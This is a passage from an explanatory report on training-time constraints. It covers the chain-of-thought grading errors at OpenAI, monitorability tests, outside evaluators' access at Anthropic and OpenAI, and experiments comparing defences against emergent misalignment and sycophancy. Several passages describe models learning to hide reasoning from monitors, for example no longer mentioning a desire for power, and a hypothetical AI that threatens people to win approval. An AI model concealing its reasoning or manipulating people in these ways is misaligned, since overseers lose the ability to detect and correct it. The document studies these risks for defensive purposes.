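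Redwood Research thinks that an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% error, if the inspector knew what to look for. The sampling formula gives a 99.98% chance of catching that error, and at most a 1% chance for the earlier one. Auditors could improve the odds by taking extra samples from influential parts of the run, such as the end. They could also check each training environment separately, since Redwood suspects that many groups built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all followed the rule. Redwood guesses that a process able to catch most faulty environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

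It also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the code. The developer takes a recorded attempt at a task, changes only the chain of thought and computes the reward again. If the rule holds, then for any two chains of thought c and c′:

reward(prompt, c, answer) = reward(prompt, c′, answer)

Some graders give slightly different scores each time they grade the same output, so the developer has to compare the change in score with this ordinary variation. A grader that receives the chain of thought but nearly always ignores it could still pass the test.

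OpenAI built an automated system to detect this problem and found its own violations by running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. It is unclear whether that means 1.5% of the whole reinforcement learning run or of only one part.

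OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect, mainly because giving the grader the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected.

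The reviewer mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the error, but could not rule out a rare effect. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received a lower reward only in those, this would affect about 15 of every million attempts overall. These would be too few to change the average scores noticeably, but they might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The monitorability score might not change either, because the model's reasoning would otherwise stay the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

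Estimating the risk better would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Before publication, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions to its post. The reviewer still judged that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

### When the rule holds but the reasoning still changes

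A developer can keep the chain of thought out of every reward calculation and still affect it. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model had to work out which objects would activate a detector. The researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final output and left the chain of thought ungraded. They conclude that the effect of such a penalty can spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final output.

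If an earlier model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a later model trained on its text may also copy the habit, even if the later model's own training followed the rule perfectly. One Redwood Research author suspects that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so rewards for answers also shape the thinking.

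The developer therefore has to measure the behaviour as well as enforce the rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also published many of its monitorability tests and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, to their system cards, which describe each model's capabilities and risks. Other developers can use the tests, and outsiders can compare successive models without access to the training records. But as the review of GPT-5.4 Thinking shows, a constant score doesn't rule out a change in something the model rarely says.

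### What outside evaluators can inspect

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company host outside evaluators with the kind of access its employees have. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated training practices, and would assess training pipelines as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

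Anthropic gave this access in October to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to know how its models were trained. Employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories.

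With such access, METR should be able to check which inputs a reward function received. Independently re-running whole segments of training would be harder because it requires the architecture. Outside review has already helped clarify one breach, since Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with explaining what happened with Opus 4.

OpenAI's arrangements give each of four organisations a narrower task. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sets out the terms of November 2026 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

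- Apollo Research will examine, among other claims, whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers. It will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.
- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records.
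- Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, not the training itself.

Apollo's task comes closest to checking a signal constraint, because a reward that penalised honest reasoning would be an incentive to conceal. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original pledge.

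Other critics focus on assessors' access to people and code. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo needs to involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, notes in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to training code. OpenAI's announcement lists source code among the resources assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

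Evaluators with full access still have far more records than they can read. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators of a training run would need to sample the records, and to know that the set they sample from is complete. A company could assure them of this by giving them fingerprints of the checkpoints, data and reward inputs during training, then letting them choose afterwards which ones to open.

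## Path constraints compared with better objectives and data

Enforcing a path constraint and letting outsiders check it takes effort that a developer could instead spend on a better objective or better training data. Few studies have tested these options on the same tasks. In one of the broadest comparisons, Kaczér and colleagues tried five defences against emergent misalignment on the same models and data.

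### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four sets of bad answers, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. Each run used 5,400 examples and a rank-32 LoRA. Of the five defences they tested, two were soft budget constraints. One penalised KL divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data, and the other penalised the squared distance between the old and new activations at every fifth layer. Preventative steering used a vector to induce malice during training, and inoculation prompting used a prompt to do the same. The fifth defence changed only the data, by adding 5% extra examples of ordinary helpful answers.

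Another language model judged the answers. Broad misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and narrow misalignment is the share for new questions on the training subject. High narrow misalignment counts as a success because it stands in for any specialised behaviour that a customer may legitimately want to teach. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets.

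| Defence | Broad misalignment, 7B | Incoherent answers, 7B | Narrow misalignment, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B | Narrow misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
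| Extra data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Extra data, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

To select data, the researchers first trained several misaligned models, none of them on the dataset they wanted to defend against. For each candidate example they computed the average loss m of the misaligned models and the loss a of the aligned model, then ranked the examples by:

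(m − a) / (a + ε)

The small constant ε stops examples with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. If a is 1.0 and m is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A misaligned model predicts the high-scoring answers badly, so training on them counteracts misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, and the researchers removed these because training on them made the models less coherent.

Steering reduced broad misalignment the most, but in the smaller model selected data reduced it almost as much and left the narrow behaviour intact. In the larger model, a 5% share of selected data was less effective. Raising the share to 20% cut broad misalignment to 0.8% and kept narrow misalignment at about 40%. At 5%, selection made little difference to broad misalignment in this model, as random prompts with answers written by the original model gave a similar rate of 5.1%. The random prompts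 also led to fewer incoherent answers, at 1.8% compared with 7.7% for selected data.

Kaczér and colleagues' summary table lists inoculation prompting as preventing emergent misalignment. That description fits the larger model, where it removed 85% of the misalignment, better than the smaller one, where it removed 39%. The feature-distance penalty made almost no difference at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. It didn't slow narrow learning either, so these penalties may have been too weak to test the idea.

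The ranking also depends on the strength chosen for each defence. With gentler steering, the 7-billion-weight model trained on medical advice had 1.5% broad and 49.5% narrow misalignment. Selected data gave nearly the same figures, 1.5% and 52.4%, but 10.6% of answers were incoherent, compared with 1.1% for steering. On legal advice, however, every steering strength tested suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. Similarly, a KL penalty with a strength of 0.03 worked well on insecure code but left 10.3% broad misalignment on medical advice. Selected data was less sensitive to the choice of strength, which matters for a company that fine-tunes models for customers and doesn't know in advance which strength the next dataset needs.

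### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

Three further tests measured whether the defences interfere with harmless learning. In the first, models solved arithmetic problems in which the symbols had changed meaning, so that "4 + 2" might mean 4 × 2. In the second, models answered questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third trained a model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the arithmetic scores averaged over three sets of changed meanings.

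| Defence | Changed arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventative steering | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Extra data, chosen at random | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
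| Extra data, selected | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the changed symbols. Kaczér and colleagues explain that the penalty opposes any change in behaviour, whether harmful or not, and this task requires a large one. But their formula alone doesn't predict such a complete failure. If the old model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives that answer a probability above 0.9, for either direction of the KL divergence. Details such as how the code averages the penalty over tokens may therefore have contributed, and the result comes from a single run.

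The penalty did no harm in Faroese, although the untrained model answered every question wrongly. The answers to the Faroese questions are phrases from an accompanying passage, so training may not have had to reverse the model's existing behaviour as directly. Steering even raised the Faroese score, and did so again over five runs, but Kaczér and colleagues can't explain why.

Steering failed in reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell to 38.3% at the strength used in the other tests, and at a fifth of that strength it was 66.0%, no better than before training. The model has to find right answers itself while the malicious vector is active, and if the vector makes them rare, the model has few to learn from. Adding random data didn't cause this problem. The researchers didn't report a test of selected data in this setting.

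Selecting data also took little compute. Ranking 10,000 candidate examples would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs. The scores on bad advice all come from single runs, and the researchers chose the strengths after seeing how each setting performed on the same datasets. Even so, this comparison favours better data over any of the soft constraints.

### When alignment data are scarce

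The advantage disappeared in a study with less suitable data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, gave each of seven methods a small set of well-behaved examples that didn't cover all the situations where misbehaviour might appear. The methods used these examples in different ways:

- Mixing adds them to the training data, sometimes with extra weight.
- A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to these prompts close to the original model's.
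- A representation penalty does the same for its internal activations.
- Gradient projection makes each task update perpendicular to the gradient of the alignment data.
- Direct preference optimisation pairs them with misaligned answers.
- Safe LoRA projects the weight changes onto directions derived from the difference between the base and aligned models.
- O-LoRA learns the task and the alignment data in perpendicular low-rank subspaces.

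One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice along with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these examples slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but made the model learn the medical task less well. All the methods faced this trade-off. The KL penalty and preference optimisation gave the best combinations of the two, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods.

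The second experiment trained Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, to find greatest common divisors using data with a hidden bias. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. The alignment data consisted of examples in which an assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection best combined mathematical skill with resistance to sycophancy, but with only six runs per method the margins of error were wide. The KL and representation penalties also looked promising.

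These results don't contradict Kaczér and colleagues as directly as they seem to. Five per cent of 5,400 examples is 270, so both groups added about the same number. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad collection of instructions, and Azarbal and colleagues also did better with a more varied dataset. Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the task data, where it opposes the learning that the developer wants, while Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs only to the alignment data.

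A reader was surprised that a KL penalty should do much better than mixing, since both teach the model to answer the same prompts well. The penalty may do better because it uses the original model's probabilities for every token, while an example contains only one answer. If the original model gives two good wordings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, training on an example with the second wording pushes the model towards that wording. The KL penalty is zero as long as both probabilities stay the same.

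The choice of alignment data limited every method. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented flattery on questions about greatest common divisors. The same pattern appeared in a toy experiment, where a model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. Retraining it on words for positive emotions destroyed its accuracy on all other categories. Adding one word from another category restored accuracy on that word but usually on little else. Adding five words often improved accuracy on further categories too. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained ones, were the hardest to protect.

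### What automated researchers chose

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 choose methods for reducing ten problems in small open-weight models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method could use up to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen.

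The study gives more information about which techniques the agents proposed than about which ones won. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% preference optimisation. To protect general ability, 63% added either a KL penalty towards the original model or a sample of ordinary instruction data. Since that figure combines the two, it can't show whether the constraint or the data worked better. Many methods used both kinds of tool. One method against deception trained only a small LoRA in the attention layers, on data that paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts so that the model had to respond to whether the statement was true.

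One experiment on sycophancy did separate objectives from data. The researchers restricted what the agents could use and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term towards a frozen copy | 18.7% |
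| No restriction on the training method | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data. In their work, the KL term can set a target as well as limit drift. For instance, it can train the model to answer a user who has stated an opinion the way the frozen copy answers a neutral question. The best unrestricted method first steered the copy away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate it. This is stronger evidence for improving the training signal than for restricting the model's movement. However, each setting had only one run, and the scores come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

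In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 could create data but not change the training method. With about 2,400 examples, it brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic attributes better alignment in its recent models to changes in safety training, including better data, reinforcement learning environments and rewards. It does not compare these changes with path constraints, so this shows that better objectives and data can improve behaviour, but not that they work better than path constraints.

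### Whether the specification problem only moves

Developers also have to specify a path constraint. A KL penalty needs a reference model and prompts on which to compare the two models, gradient projection needs examples of the behaviour to protect, and gradient routing needs labels. A developer who can't say what to reward may not be able to specify these either. In the mathematics experiment, for instance, examples about capital cities did not protect the model's answers about divisors.

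The usual reply is that a crude limit can still be useful, whereas a crude objective is dangerous because optimisation searches for whatever scores highest and so tends to find the objective's mistakes. A limit can reduce the damage even if the developer doesn't know what those mistakes are. Suppose a reference model gives a misleading answer 1% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores that answer far above all others. If the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 0.1 nats, the misleading answer can't rise above about 8%, however large the mistaken score is.

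But the same limit also stops an excellent answer that starts at 1% from rising above 8%, and 8% may be far too often for a dangerous answer. So the reply works only if the reference model is already acceptable and the useful changes are small by the chosen measure. The arithmetic test did not meet the second condition. Weight distance can also fail because broad misalignment sometimes requires smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment.

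Chen and colleagues limited the results of training instead of its path. For a week, twelve agents trained a 32-billion-weight model to score well in automated safety audits, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed this check, while the best version that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. This simple rule caught a weakness in a complicated objective because the researchers had foreseen it, but it wouldn't have caught one they hadn't thought of.

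The reference model makes some constraints easier to specify than objectives. If its answers to certain prompts are already good, developers can require the trained model to keep answering them the same way without defining what makes an answer good. This helps preserve behaviour that a model already has, but doesn't show how to create behaviour that it lacks.

### Byrnes's dilemma

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes a difficulty in deciding how much to restrict learning. He considers a hypothetical AI with two learning processes, one that improves its knowledge of the world and one that adjusts its desires to match a reward function. If the second process continues long enough, the desires come to fit the reward function, including its errors. An AI rewarded for human approval might learn to get approval by threatening people. Stopping the process early avoids this, but the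 AI then keeps whatever desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random seed.

Byrnes considers this dependence on accidents the smaller danger of stopping early. The larger danger is that the AI must apply half-formed concepts to situations unlike any in training. A concept such as human flourishing combines many associations that usually agree. New technology could make them conflict, and the AI would no longer receive reward signals to help it decide which matter. Turner's hope of shaping values early with imperfect rewards has the same problem.

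Stopping all changes to an AI's desires at a fixed time doesn't solve the problem, because the AI may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since it can learn the first directly from people's visible reactions. He finds selective restrictions more promising. On his account, human compassion works partly this way: the brain updates what it has learned about recognising other people only when they are present, so people don't gradually learn to ignore the suffering of someone they can't see. A comparable rule in an AI would be a signal constraint, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build a safe one.

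Byrnes's argument concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he regards KL penalties on language models as mostly a separate matter because they limit behaviour instead of desires. One commenter objected that current models already extend human moral judgements to new cases quite well. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, which he thinks is mainly because they imitate human text, but he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence. Both sides of the dilemma already appear on a small scale in existing models, since reward models can be overoptimised and the copies of BERT learned different rules after training with different random seeds.

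### The mechanisms compared

The table includes selected data for comparison. Each figure for lost capability comes from one experiment and may not carry over to other models or tasks.

| Mechanism | What the developer must specify | What it enforces exactly | Cost in capability | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms or orthogonal weights | A surface and its size | Norms or angles of the weights | None for fixed norms, which slightly improved training; strict orthogonality lost some of the gain | Honest and deceptive networks can both satisfy it |
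| Projection of updates | Examples of the behaviour to protect, and how many directions to remove | Zero movement along the listed directions, if applied after the optimiser | 0.3 points on a coding task | The important directions change, or training finds another route |
| KL penalty | A reference model, prompts and a strength | Nothing | None in Faroese, total on changed arithmetic | Misalignment can return once the penalty ends |
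| Early stopping at a drift limit | A reference model, a measure and a limit | Measured drift of the checkpoint kept | All later improvement | Small drift can include rare, severe errors |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some unwanted examples | Which weights labelled examples can change | 5% of compute on general knowledge, 38% on related subjects | Unlabelled examples can teach the kept weights |
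| Preventative steering | A direction for the trait and a strength | Nothing about the trained model | None in supervised tests, severe in reinforcement learning | Too much strength makes answers incoherent |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait | Nothing | Little in the tests above | Other prompts can bring the trait back |
| Certified box of weights | A measurable property and test examples | The property, for every setting in the box | Severe in the hardest digit test | The box leaves too little room in large networks |
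| Differentially private training | A limit on each example's gradient, and a noise level | A bound on the influence of one example | Performance of non-private models from about five years earlier | Repeated examples weaken the guarantee |
| Keeping reasoning out of the reward | Which text the graders may receive | No direct grading of the reasoning, if the code is correct | Not measured | Coding errors, and indirect pressure from graded answers |
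| Selected training data | Good examples and known misaligned models | Nothing | No clear loss in the tests above | Protection may not reach subjects unlike the added data |
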